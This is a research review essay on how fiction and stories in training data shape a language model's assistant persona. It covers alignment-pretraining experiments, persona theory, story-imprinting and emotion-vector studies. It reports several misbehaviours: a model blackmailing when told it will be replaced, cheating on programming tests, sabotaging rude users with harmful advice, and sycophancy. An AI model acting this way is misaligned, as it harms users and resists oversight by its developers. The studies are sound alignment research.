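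These results support Kutasov and colleagues' claim that good examples and explanations work best together. They also suggest a use for stories, since a story can both describe a principle and show a character acting on it. But assigning ships and writing code mostly require applying exact rules. A model may extend a general attitude, such as honesty, to a new situation more easily than it can guess how a rule it hasn't practised should work.

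### Thousands of novels about kind AIs

The Hyperstition project tried to improve AI behaviour with fiction alone, and on a much larger scale. "Hyperstition" here refers to the idea that a story can help make itself come true. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, the project's founder, Aaron Silverbook, initially asked for about $5,000 to build a website and generate thousands of books, in the hope that developers would later train on them.

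The first collection contained about 5,000 novel-length retellings of existing plots, each with a helpful AI added. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Silverbook explains that language models were poor at planning novels and ending them at the right point, so the project gave them plot outlines to follow. The outlines came from summaries of popular public-domain fiction and from a collection of plots on Wikipedia. The project added three randomly chosen story conventions to each outline for variety.

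For the second collection, Silverbook's team wrote about an invented kind of benevolent creature with no history in the training data, and left AI out altogether. If a model has read many stories in which AIs turn on people, stories about good AIs have to compete with them. The team planned to train a model on the creature stories and then tell it that it was one of these creatures. Silverbook did not really expect this to work, but thought it was worth trying because it would take few resources.

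*Special Persona Training*, the project's second report, describes 40,000 stories, each about 10,000 words long and illustrating three principles from Anthropic's constitution. The stories are set in places such as ancient Egypt, Song dynasty China and America during the Great Depression, and the creature might be an adviser, a village elder or a member of the household. Some principles were awkward to turn into plots. For example, a story about preventing human extinction seemed to need a villain who wanted to cause it.

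Tice and colleagues tested these two fiction collections, using 881 million tokens of the novels and 346 million of the creature stories. They found both much less effective than their own documents about AIs in dilemmas, and they describe the outcome as negative. *Special Persona Training* calls the result for the creature stories "mildly positive" because it compares them with ordinary web text rather than with those documents.

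Silverbook ended the project more pessimistic about fiction. According to the project's report, stories seemed to work less well than dense, repetitive statements that the creatures are always good and that the model is one of them. The report describes this finding as tentative and gives no figures for it. Silverbook suspects that the stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough to train a model efficiently, and suggests trying something closer to a cartoon for toddlers. Even if the method worked, a deployed model that believed it was a benevolent spirit would be mistaken about what it is, which could confuse it in other ways.

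Anthropic got a clear improvement from 14 million tokens of stories, about a twenty-fifth as much text as the creature stories that Tice and colleagues used. One likely reason is that more of the text in Anthropic's stories is about the AI. The later ones averaged about 2,500 tokens and narrated the AI's decisions, whereas the Hyperstition novels averaged almost 170,000 tokens and the good character was often a minor one. Tice and colleagues also suspect that a model as small as theirs cannot apply a lesson from a gentle story to a question about deceiving its developers. Anthropic's models were larger and more capable. Nobody has trained the same model on both sets of stories, so it's impossible to tell whether the difference in results comes from the stories or the models.

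### Why did Anthropic succeed where OpenAI did not?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI found no consistent benefit on realistic tests, but blackmail was one of the few tests on which documents about good AI did help. Much of Anthropic's evidence for its stories comes from that test and two others of the same kind. If Anthropic had tested the stories on OpenAI's coding tasks, it might have found no effect there either. Results on Anthropic's broader automated assessment did improve after training on constitution documents, but that assessment uses a different set of tests from both of these.

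The documents also had different aims. Anthropic's, like Google DeepMind's documents about Gemini, described the character that the finished model would play rather than various fictional AIs, and tied that character's decisions to a single set of principles. OpenAI's list of alternatives it had not tried includes documents about a model's own spec and examples of reasoning about how to follow it.

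Later training probably matters at least as much as the stories. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, Anthropic's models were trained on the documents and then on harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's model had no safety training. If this explains their different results, stories are useful alongside good post-training but work poorly in its place. Kutasov and colleagues take a similar view of their own methods.

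Some of the improvement at either company could also be an artefact of testing. OpenAI points out that documents about AI dilemmas may teach a model to recognise tests and behave well for that reason. The blackmail scenario is contrived, with a secret affair and a shutdown planned for the same afternoon, and it resembles the plots of many stories that models train on. Anthropic's stories mostly avoided such plots, so test recognition is less likely to explain their effect than that of documents full of high-stakes dilemmas.

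The post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that fabricated documents could make a model mistrust its developer. This objection applies less to clearly fictional stories than to Anthropic's other documents, which imitate real blog posts and academic papers, because fiction does not deceive its readers by describing invented people. In a reply to the post, a defender of the method says that a model with good values from the start may be less likely to resent its training than one that acquires them later.

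## How do characters in stories change the Assistant?

Stories about people can change how the Assistant behaves, even when no AI appears in them. In one experiment, a model was trained on stories in which a helper starts giving harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice to rude users but stayed helpful to polite ones. The Assistant mostly picked up the habits of characters who resembled it. Other researchers have found that models use some of the same internal features for the Assistant as for characters in stories. It is much less clear how strong these effects are in ordinary training, where any one kind of story is a tiny part of the text.

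### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a theory that could explain such effects. In this theory, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AIs. Post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. The three Anthropic researchers say that others had the idea before them, and that they aimed to name it and collect the evidence.

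A language model can be compared to an author. In one example, a base model continues a story in which Linda wants a job reference from her former colleague David, who secretly wants the job himself. To continue it sensibly, the model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. On this view, a chat with an AI is also dialogue that the model writes, and the Assistant is a character in it.

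The theory also predicts what a model will learn from a training example. If the example pairs a prompt x with a response y, the question is what sort of character would respond to x with y. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. This resembles Bayes' rule:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character).

Suppose a model starts with a 1 percent probability that the Assistant is malicious and 99 percent that it is careful. Suppose also that a malicious programmer writes insecure code half the time, and a careful one 1 percent of the time. One example of insecure code then raises the probability of malice to 34 percent, and a second raises it to 96 percent. These numbers are invented, and training doesn't literally do this calculation, but it illustrates how a few narrow examples could change a whole character.

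Emergent misalignment fits this pattern, since models fine-tuned on insecure code have produced text expressing a desire to harm people. In a stranger case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds output that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. The theory also explains why insecure code causes much less misalignment when the user in each training example asks for it, because an assistant that writes such code on request is only following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

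Sometimes the character is recognisably a fictional AI. When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". Paperclip-obsessed AIs are common in writing about AI takeover, and it is hard to see how Claude's post-training could have rewarded that goal. The opening words already implied a secret goal, so the result shows where the model gets such a goal when prompted for one, but doesn't show that the Assistant has one. Marks and colleagues want developers to supply better role models than HAL 9000 and the Terminator, especially for traits that fictional characters seldom have, such as being comfortable without a lasting memory.

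The theory is hard to disprove because behavior that doesn't fit the character can be attributed to the underlying model that writes it. When a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer, this counted as evidence that the Assistant draws on human characters. When a model says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute the error to the underlying model's limited ability, not to the character. That explanation is plausible, but it leaves few observations that could count against the theory. Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the character explains everything an AI assistant does, or whether the underlying model could have goals of its own.

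### Helpers who turn on rude people

In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, an open Chinese model, on short stories about people. A language model wrote each story's dialogue first, then added narration around it. Each story became a training example in which a user asks for a story and the Assistant writes it. The request never mentioned the trait the researchers wanted to track.

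In one experiment, researchers trained versions of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories each. In every story, someone asks a knowledgeable person for help with an everyday matter, such as planning a trip. In the benign stories, both people are polite and the advice is good. In the sabotage stories, the person asking suddenly becomes abusive, and the helper stays outwardly friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. Both characters are human, and the insults never mention robots or machines. Each version's training set included 0, 100 or 2,000 sabotage stories.

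Another model then played the user in 12 new situations, such as adjusting an insulin dose or dealing with a circuit breaker that keeps tripping. After training on 100 sabotage stories, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. After training on only benign stories, it did so in 0.9 percent of conversations with rude users. In one conversation, a model trained on sabotage stories gave careful advice about the breaker until the user insulted it, then recommended bypassing the breaker.

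The 100 sabotage stories were only 1.7 percent of the training set, but they were the only ones in which anyone insulted the helper, so the model never trained on a story in which an insulted helper kept giving good advice. People in ordinary fiction respond to insults in many ways, which would probably make it harder for a model to learn any one response.

The 16 percent figure also depends on the type of test. A model that drops its safety advice after an insult might be giving in to an angry user rather than sabotaging them. The researchers therefore ran a second test with fixed messages, in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice and the user then asked the model to choose between two options. In one case, the parent of an eight-month-old asks whether to stir banana or honey into the baby's oatmeal, and honey is the dangerous choice because it can give infants botulism.

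On this test, GPT-4.1 almost never chose the unsafe option after training on 100 sabotage stories. After 2,000, it chose the unsafe option for 8 to 64 percent of rude users, depending on the scenario, and still almost never for polite ones. Kimi-K2.6 was easier to influence, and chose the unsafe option for 3 to 22 percent of rude users after only 100 stories. But in one scenario, a Kimi model trained only on benign stories recommended an unsafe painkiller to 13 percent of rude users, so the sabotage stories were not the only cause. These results are strong evidence that 2,000 stories can teach this behaviour, but mixed evidence that 100 can.

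### A preference that no character states

Fiction often shows what characters feel without having them say it. To test whether a model also learns from feelings that are only implied, the researchers wrote stories in which a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets while the narration hints at enjoyment or distaste. In one story, Shan asks about a formula, and the helper, Reese, stops typing mid-keystroke before answering correctly. Two language models checked every story, and the researchers discarded any in which either model found a stated preference.

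In one experiment, Kimi-K2.6 was trained on 4,000 stories of one kind, then asked to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task, such as comforting someone who has lost a job. The probability that it chose the spreadsheet task was 43 percent after neutral stories, 66 percent after stories in which the helper seemed to like spreadsheets, and 16 percent after stories in which the helper seemed to dislike them.

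The effect extended to tasks that did not appear in the stories. The model trained on helpers who liked spreadsheets chose a logic puzzle over a request for comforting books or films 61 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the model trained on helpers who disliked spreadsheets. In a second version, models trained on stories about a helper who liked Latin chose Latin 81 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when the helper liked botany. These preferences carried over strongly to the choice between Ancient Greek and zoology, and more weakly to the choice between linguistics and geology.

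Helpers in the stories who seemed to like spreadsheets also seemed to dislike emotional support, and vice versa, so each shift in the model's preferences combines two lessons. The test measured only whether the model favoured option A or option B. The reluctant helpers in the stories never did worse work on a spreadsheet, but the test doesn't show whether a model trained on those stories would.

### Bees, crows and the affinity effect

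To find out which characters have the most influence, the researchers gave two kinds of character different reactions to the same event. The helper is polite and useful in 4,000 stories and dismissive in another 4,000. In half of each set, the person asking for help forbids something, such as editing a draft. The helpful character then starts talking about bees, and the dismissive one about crows.

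The reactions are deliberately nonsensical, so if the Assistant brings up bees when a user tells it not to edit a draft, it almost certainly learned this from the stories. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped, in case one animal was easier to learn than the other.

In test conversations, Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful character's reaction about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive character's about 10 percent. The researchers call this the affinity effect. They also found it when they replaced the dismissive character with a sarcastic helper, a saboteur, a peer who both asks and answers questions, or a polite person asking for help. The gap was smallest with the person asking for help, whose reaction the model showed about 20 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the helper's. The effect also appeared when the trigger was rudeness and the reactions were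 talking like a pirate or like Shakespeare.

The models had learned both reactions. When a system prompt told the Assistant to be dismissive, it switched to the dismissive character's animal. In another test, the rival character was sarcastic, wrote numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. As the researchers added these habits to the system prompt one at a time, the model generally reacted more like that character.

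Affinity doesn't depend on post-training. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, a base model with no settled Assistant, on the same stories. They then used a description and sample conversations to introduce either a helpful AI or Fred, a character who would rather watch television than answer questions. The helpful AI mostly adopted the reactions of helpful characters, while Fred reacted more like the dismissive and sarcastic ones.

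If the affinity effect holds in ordinary training, the Assistant may learn little from a good deed performed by an unpleasant character. It may also pick up a bad habit more easily from a knowledgeable, polite adviser than from an obvious villain, and a filter that looks for villains would miss the adviser. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also found that stories about AIs did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about people. That fits the earlier finding that a story about a man dying of thirst influenced a model's answer about being shut down.

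### Characters from famous universities

The researchers also used the affinity effect to learn which people the Assistant resembles. They wrote stories with a blank for the name of the helper's university and filled it with either an elite university, such as Yale or MIT, or a less prestigious one, such as Wichita State or the University of Northern Iowa. The name appears on mugs and sweatshirts but plays no part in the conversation. When the other person says they are confused, the helper starts to mention otters or octopuses.

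GPT-4.1 adopted the elite characters' reaction in 49.6 percent of conversations and the other characters' reaction in 21.7 percent. The elite characters had more influence in all six comparisons, which used different animals and amounts of narration, but the gap varied widely, from 3 to 28 percentage points. In Kimi-K2.6, the gap was 32 points with one learning rate and only 3 with a higher one.

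GPT-4.1's moral views also shifted. In another set of 6,000 stories, one character argues for prioritising either protecting future generations or helping people alive today. The set has three versions, which differ only in which universities the characters come from. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 favoured future generations after training on each version.

| Training stories | Answers to open questions | Choice between two charities |
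|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

On the open questions, the share of answers favouring the future doubled when elite characters argued for it. The charity results are harder to interpret because training on the stories with randomly assigned universities already moved the model most of the way towards favouring the future. The characters' universities affected these results mainly when elite characters argued for the present.

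The researchers doubt that the model is simply deferring to prestigious sources, because the credibility of sources mattered little in the study by Slocum and colleagues. They suggest that the Assistant resembles elite graduates because it is an expert on many technical subjects, or that representing it as an elite graduate helped the model do well in post-training. Familiarity could also explain the result, since Harvard and MIT probably appear far more often in training text than Wichita State. Universities known mainly for their sports teams would make a useful comparison.

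### Is the model only matching words?

The researchers argue that word association can't explain all of their results. It could lead a model to mention bees after "don't" just because the two words were often close together in its training stories. But insults and harmful advice use different words in each situation, and the test situations were new. The Assistant also says it would prefer another task, which no helper in the spreadsheet stories does. The bees and crows followed the same trigger, so matching on the trigger alone would not favour the helpful character. Finally, models sometimes reacted to a prohibition in the user's first message, although prohibitions always came later in the stories.

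One weakness in this argument is that helpful characters also write in a style similar to the Assistant's. The model could be matching the style of the conversation so far without representing a character. The university experiment is the best answer to this objection because its stories were identical apart from the name, and the test conversations were not about universities. But its results varied a lot with the animals and the training settings.

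The researchers describe this effect as a match between the model's internal states in stories and in chats. During training, the model's state just after the trigger in a story leads to some behaviour. In a chat, the model is more likely to produce that behaviour if its state just after the trigger is similar to what it was in the story. The researchers do not say how to measure that similarity, so their account describes their results but does not predict which characters will matter.

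The persona selection model has difficulty explaining these results. In training, the Assistant only wrote stories that users requested, and a kind author can write about sabotage. The theory depends on what sort of character would respond this way, but the examples show little beyond a willingness to write fiction. The pretraining data also probably didn't include a type of person who talks about bees whenever somebody forbids something, so there was likely no such character to select.

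A looser version of the theory fits better. If the model represents the Assistant partly as a helpful person, then training that changes how it represents helpful people will also change the Assistant. In this version, the Assistant still shares features with other characters, but training can do more than select from a fixed set of them.

*Story Imprinting* shows that characters in stories can influence the Assistant, but how much they do so when stories are a small part of the data is uncertain. Simple triggered behaviours survived when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chat conversations. But rival characters had a substantially weaker effect when they trained the base model on a mixture that resembled pretraining data. The experiments don't establish how much the characters in existing novels have already influenced the Assistant.

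### Villains inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for characters in the internal activity of versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had fine-tuned on wrong answers in a single field. A version trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

The team used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into 2.1 million features, and picked 1,000 that became more active after the harmful training. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see which would cause misconduct. The feature with the strongest effect represents what they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misconduct.

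The texts that activate this feature most are usually quotations from morally questionable characters. Five more of the ten strongest features respond to fiction or narration, including sarcastic fan fiction, fan fiction about conflict, and first-person narrative. Sarcasm is a common theme. One feature responds to satirical bad advice, and another to descriptions of the opposite of common sense.

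Different training examples seem to bring out different characters. Cartoonishly wrong advice, such as never seeing a doctor, activated the feature for sarcasm in fiction more than subtly wrong advice did. Models trained on the cartoonish advice also gave more absurd or satirical answers. Separate experiments used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" or "edgy" persona.

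These findings support the persona selection model, because the autoencoder learned its features from pretraining text and the same features control the misconduct of a finished assistant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes a similar case by extracting such a persona before any harmful fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues also checked that the effect depends on which features are strengthened. In three open models, strengthening randomly chosen features caused coherent misconduct in at most 0.2 percent of answers on average, compared with 2 to 5 percent for features selected for their apparent meaning.

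None of this shows that the model learned about villains from novels, and neither do the web pages that Vetter and colleagues ranked. Wang and colleagues also interpreted the features using open collections of text, not GPT-4o's own training data.

Lu and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, found a direction in models' internal activity with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful professionals. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human characters. This may be why helpful people in stories influence the Assistant more than dismissive ones do.

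### Emotions in stories and in the Assistant

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used stories to find representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation. To get a vector for an emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories about it and subtracted the average across all the emotions:

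v(emotion) = mean activity in its stories − mean activity across emotions.

They also removed patterns that are common in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user says they have taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and feel great, the vector for terror is more active than when the dose is 1,000 milligrams, although only one digit has changed.

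The model doesn't seem to have a separate set of emotion vectors for the Assistant. The researchers extracted vectors from dialogues between a human and an AI, and from the same dialogues with ordinary names in place of "Human" and "Assistant", and the two sets were very similar. Vectors extracted from the stories also resembled the vectors for whoever was speaking in a dialogue.

Changing these vectors changed the Assistant's behaviour. The team used a version of the blackmail test in which the AI, called Alex, learns that it is about to be replaced. They ran it on an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too often. The table shows the blackmail rate after they slightly strengthened or weakened one vector.

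| Change to the model's activity | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Stronger desperation | 72% |
| Weaker desperation | 0% |
| Stronger calm | 0% |
| Weaker calm | 66% |

Strengthening the desperation vector also made the model cheat more on programming tasks it could not complete honestly. The cheating rate rose from about 5 to about 70 percent across the range of strengths tested. In one example, the vector led the model to cheat, but its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation, so someone reading the transcript would have missed the cause.

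These results support the idea behind Anthropic's stories about a calm, secure AI, but they also suggest a drawback. Strengthening the vector for calm, happiness or love made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users who were wrong. With the love vector strengthened, the Assistant told a user who claimed to paint the future that the paintings might reflect "extraordinary intuition". Weakening these vectors reduced the sycophancy but made the answers harsher.

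Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this means the model feels anything. The results also don't show that the model learned about desperation from fiction, since the researchers used stories to find the vectors and did not vary the training data. The model could also have learned from complaints to customer service and posts about eviction, which describe desperate people too.

Experiments with the vectors suggest how narration could have changed the choice of spreadsheet tasks. Strengthening the hostility vector while the model processed a description of an activity made the model less likely to choose that activity, and strengthening the bliss vector made it more likely. A story in which someone tenses up at a spreadsheet might similarly lead the model to associate spreadsheet tasks with an unpleasant emotion. Researchers could check this by measuring the vectors before and after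 training on the spreadsheet stories.

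## Does the story form matter, or only what the text says?

The evidence so far suggests that a story teaches a model values more through its content than through its form, in which characters want something, make choices and live with the results. The form does seem able to strengthen or weaken the content's effect. This evidence is indirect, because most experiments that found an effect of stories compared them with text on other subjects or with no extra text, rather than with a report or essay that had the same events and judgments. Such a report or essay might teach the same values equally well.

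Story form also consists of several features. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) treats narrative as a property of how a text is written, and scores web pages on features such as viewpoint, conflict, how events are placed in time, and concrete detail. A novel usually has all of these, so an experiment that changes only one tests part of what makes a text a story.

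### Changing one feature at a time

After abandoning attribution, Brazilek and Dunn tested their matched passages about animal welfare by training models on them. For each of ten features of writing, they had 100 pairs of passages meant to differ only in that feature.

One pair concerns an animal stuck in a ventilation shaft. In the narrative version, a crew member opens a panel, looks inside, sees the animal and carefully starts to free it. The other version states that the panel is open, a trapped animal is inside and a crew member is getting it out.

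The researchers fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on either the 100 passages with a feature or the 100 without it, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They tested the models on 50 questions with two prepared answers each, one that favors the animals and one that acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion, for example by accepting a trade-off. Both answers use nearly the same vocabulary because, in an earlier version of the experiment, familiarity with words like "cruelty" had looked like a change of stance.

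The preference score is the average log-probability per token of the pro-animal answer minus that of the other answer, averaged over the 50 questions. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with a feature than after training on the matching passages without it.

| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
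| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative adjectives | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Present instead of distant past | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

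Narrative structure strengthened the pro-animal stance in both models. In Llama, the effect was almost as large as that of moral vocabulary. The difference of 0.162 means the pro-animal answer became about 18 percent more probable per token relative to the other answer. In Mistral, it became only 3 percent more probable.

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts one, but only the scene from text that describes a scene. This explains the effects of moral vocabulary and hedging well, but the effect of narrative structure less well, since neither passage about the ventilation shaft states a moral position. They suggest that narrative has an effect because a sequence of events makes an outcome follow from a cause. A simpler possibility is that the narrative version shows someone treating an animal "carefully", a word missing from the other version. If other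 pairs have similar differences, part of the apparent effect of form is an effect of content.

Sensory detail weakened the stance, which complicates the use of fiction because novelists are usually advised to include details such as the feel of cold steel and the sound of scraping claws. If the effects of narrative structure and sensory detail simply added up, which the experiment didn't test, a passage with both would raise the score by about 0.10 in Llama and lower it by about 0.04 in Mistral. Psychologists have found that people change their attitudes more when absorbed in a concrete story than when given a direct argument, so models may not respond to stories as human readers do.

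A position doesn't always have to be explicit, either. As the previous section described, a model picked up a preference for spreadsheets from stories that conveyed it only through the helper's body language. But that model trained on 4,000 full stories, while Brazilek and Dunn used 100 passages of about a sentence each, too short for much of a plot. Each of their training sets contained about 14,000 characters, roughly the length of a magazine article.

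Both models also favoured the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions before any of this training. The narrative passages weakened Llama's stance, but less than the matching passages did. Only moral vocabulary, evaluative adjectives and severe harm raised Llama's score above its starting point of 0.774. The narrative passages raised Mistral's score slightly, from 0.594 to 0.627, and the matching passages left it almost unchanged. So for Llama, the experiment mostly shows which kinds of writing preserve a stance that a model already has.

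The Mistral result for narrative is also statistically weak. Its p-value was 0.02, and a standard correction for testing ten features at once would require a value below 0.005. The Llama result, at 0.003, would meet that threshold.

### Same words, different frame

Another approach is to keep the sentences and change how they are presented. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each training set expressed one belief about the self, such as being worthless or capable. They then gave the models a questionnaire, written by clinicians, with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one for each belief.

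The researchers trained three models on the same sentences, presented in four ways. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the trained belief after training, when asked kinds of questions the training had not covered.

| Presentation of the sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Thoughts of a person called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
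| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The presentation clearly mattered, but even the worksheet kept more than half of the effect. The version that attributed the thoughts to Sam, the closest of the four to fiction, kept 75 to 81 percent. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgments about Sam most, but they also changed their judgments about themselves and about Jordan, who never appeared in training.

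The model's own replies may have had an advantage partly because the test also involved choosing a first-person reply. Sam's thoughts are also not a story, since nothing happens to Sam because of them. Wu and colleagues studied beliefs about the self, and moral values might spread differently.

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, did the reverse, keeping the form and changing the content. They had Claude write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on Anthropic's constitution, and a similar number based on a values-free handbook about careful work. They used each collection to train a small add-on for a 4-billion-parameter model. The constitution add-on made the model better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and almost stopped it from leaking embarrassing information in simulated office tasks. The handbook add-on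 made jailbreaks more successful. Evidently, stories and advice about conscientious work were not enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks without the values. Each collection mixed stories with advice, so the result can't show which did more.

Some aspects of form help a model learn, such as the worked examples in Baines and colleagues' charter documents, but a case report can show someone applying a rule as well as a story can. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that present a false claim as true, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F. These documents implanted the claim better than an equal amount of plain explanatory text. Their advantage may come from variety, because in another test the model applied a claim more widely when the documents came from more varied writing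 prompts.

A model can also learn a form without a visible change in its conduct. Google DeepMind found that many of its example conversations opened by validating the user's feelings, and suspected that this encouraged Gemini to go along with delusions. Without those examples, the share of Gemini's replies that opened this way fell from 26 to 20 percent, but its score on a delusion test stayed about the same.

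Form can matter far more in a prompt than it has in these training experiments. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put the same bad financial advice into a prompt in eight ways. The model's later answers were misaligned 37.5 percent of the time when the advice appeared as questions and answers, and never when it appeared as neutral documents. Adding an instruction to imitate the documents raised the rate to 68 percent. Results from prompts are therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn from a story in its training data.

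### Do models discount text they recognise as fiction?

Someone who reads a novel doesn't conclude that its hero exists. If models in training also distinguished fiction from fact, fiction might influence them less than its share of the data suggests.

Slocum and colleagues found surprisingly little sign that a document's framing affects how well a model adopts its false claims. Citing well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all made no difference. They also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, and in another version they listed the false parts too. The notices reduced adoption of only the most implausible claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" had no further effect.

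When asked, the model could tell that the labelled documents were untrustworthy, and it rated many of the unlabelled ones as highly synthetic, but it did not seem to use this ability while learning from them. Baines and colleagues cite a related paper, *Negation neglect* (Mayne et al., 2026), which found that models can fail to learn negations in their training documents. A statement that something did not happen may therefore do little to stop a model from learning that it did.

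Warnings did work when they were given as system prompts in chats. Slocum and colleagues wrote chats in which the system prompt told the model that certain facts were false and that it must pretend they were true. After training on these chats, the model did not adopt the claims once the system prompt was removed. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents only partly prevented the model from adopting them. The researchers think the chats trained a separate role-playing character and left the model's usual character unchanged, but they did not look inside the model to check.

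If that explanation is right, the stories written at a user's request in *Story Imprinting* should not have changed the Assistant, because the model was obviously writing fiction, yet they did. However, the two studies measured different things. A model could learn from a ghost story how frightened people behave without learning that ghosts exist.

Models separate fact from fiction to some extent. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured this by having a model complete prompts such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" for both real and invented things. They subtracted the average probability of "real" for the fictional items from the average for the real ones, so perfect separation would score 1. Training on thousands of confident documents about a single false fact weakened this separation. A model trained on documents about thousands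 of false facts kept most of the separation when a tag before each document stated the claim. The text around a false statement may therefore limit how far its effects spread, even if a simple warning doesn't stop the model from learning it.

A model can also learn which sources to rely on. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues invented aliases for famous people and marked each definition with one of two random tags. In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag agreed with other text about the person, and definitions with the other tag contradicted it. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, all correct, and it made more use of those with the reliable tag. The difference was small but larger in bigger models. On a more direct test, though, a tag the model had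 never seen did better than the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

These results are compatible with those of Slocum and colleagues, because a model has no earlier evidence about whether text with a new disclaimer is true, whereas it does have such evidence about fiction. Ordinary text gives it plenty of evidence that Hogwarts is not a real school, but little evidence that fictional people get angry for reasons real people don't. A model might therefore learn to disregard a novel's invented places and still learn from its characters. This idea is untested. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* adds that discounting could appear in larger models trained on far more synthetic text than Slocum and colleagues used.

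### Fictional patterns in real situations

A forum post, *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment*, proposes that models learn from science fiction that an AI's goals diverge from its creators' goals, and then apply this pattern to real situations. A misbehaving model could know that HAL is fictional and still have learned from HAL what an AI does when someone tries to replace it. The post doesn't claim that such a model thinks it is in a story.

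If models kept everything they learned from fiction separate from their real conduct, neither stories about rebellious AIs nor Anthropic's stories about a well-behaved AI would change that conduct. The improvement Anthropic found is some evidence that what models learn from fiction can affect how they really behave.

The post suggests a test that would be easy to run. A researcher would use either dramatic or mundane language to describe an AI that is about to be replaced, then ask a model either to write a science fiction story about it or to predict realistically what would happen. The researcher would count how often the AI in the answer sabotages its replacement, copies itself elsewhere or tries to influence the people in charge. If dramatic language led to more misconduct even in the realistic predictions, that would suggest that fictional patterns affect answers outside fiction.

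The author accepts that such a test would not be conclusive, because its questions are only about a hypothetical AI. Dramatic language could also affect the prediction for reasons other than stories. News reports and warnings about AI risk can be dramatic too, and a tense description may make an unusual outcome seem more plausible. The test would show whether style influences a prediction, but researchers would have to change the training data to show that the influence came from stories.

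### An experiment that could decide

To test directly whether the story form matters, researchers could write about the same events, with the same judgments, as stories, reports and arguments, and train a separate copy of the same model on each form. For example, all three versions could describe a pharmacist who finds out that she has given a customer the wrong tablets.

| Form | Possible text |
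|---|---|
| Story | Closing up, she counted the tablets again and realised the old man had gone home with the wrong ones. She rang him first. Her manager could wait. |
| Report | At closing time, a pharmacist found that a customer had received the wrong tablets. She telephoned him before informing her manager, because he was at risk. |
| Argument | A pharmacist who finds at closing time that a customer has the wrong tablets should telephone him before informing her manager, because he is at risk. |

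No published study appears to have compared stories with other texts that have the same content. Wu and colleagues came close, but they varied how single thoughts were presented, not whole events. Tice and colleagues also tested stories, as did Anthropic, but neither team isolated the effect of the story form.

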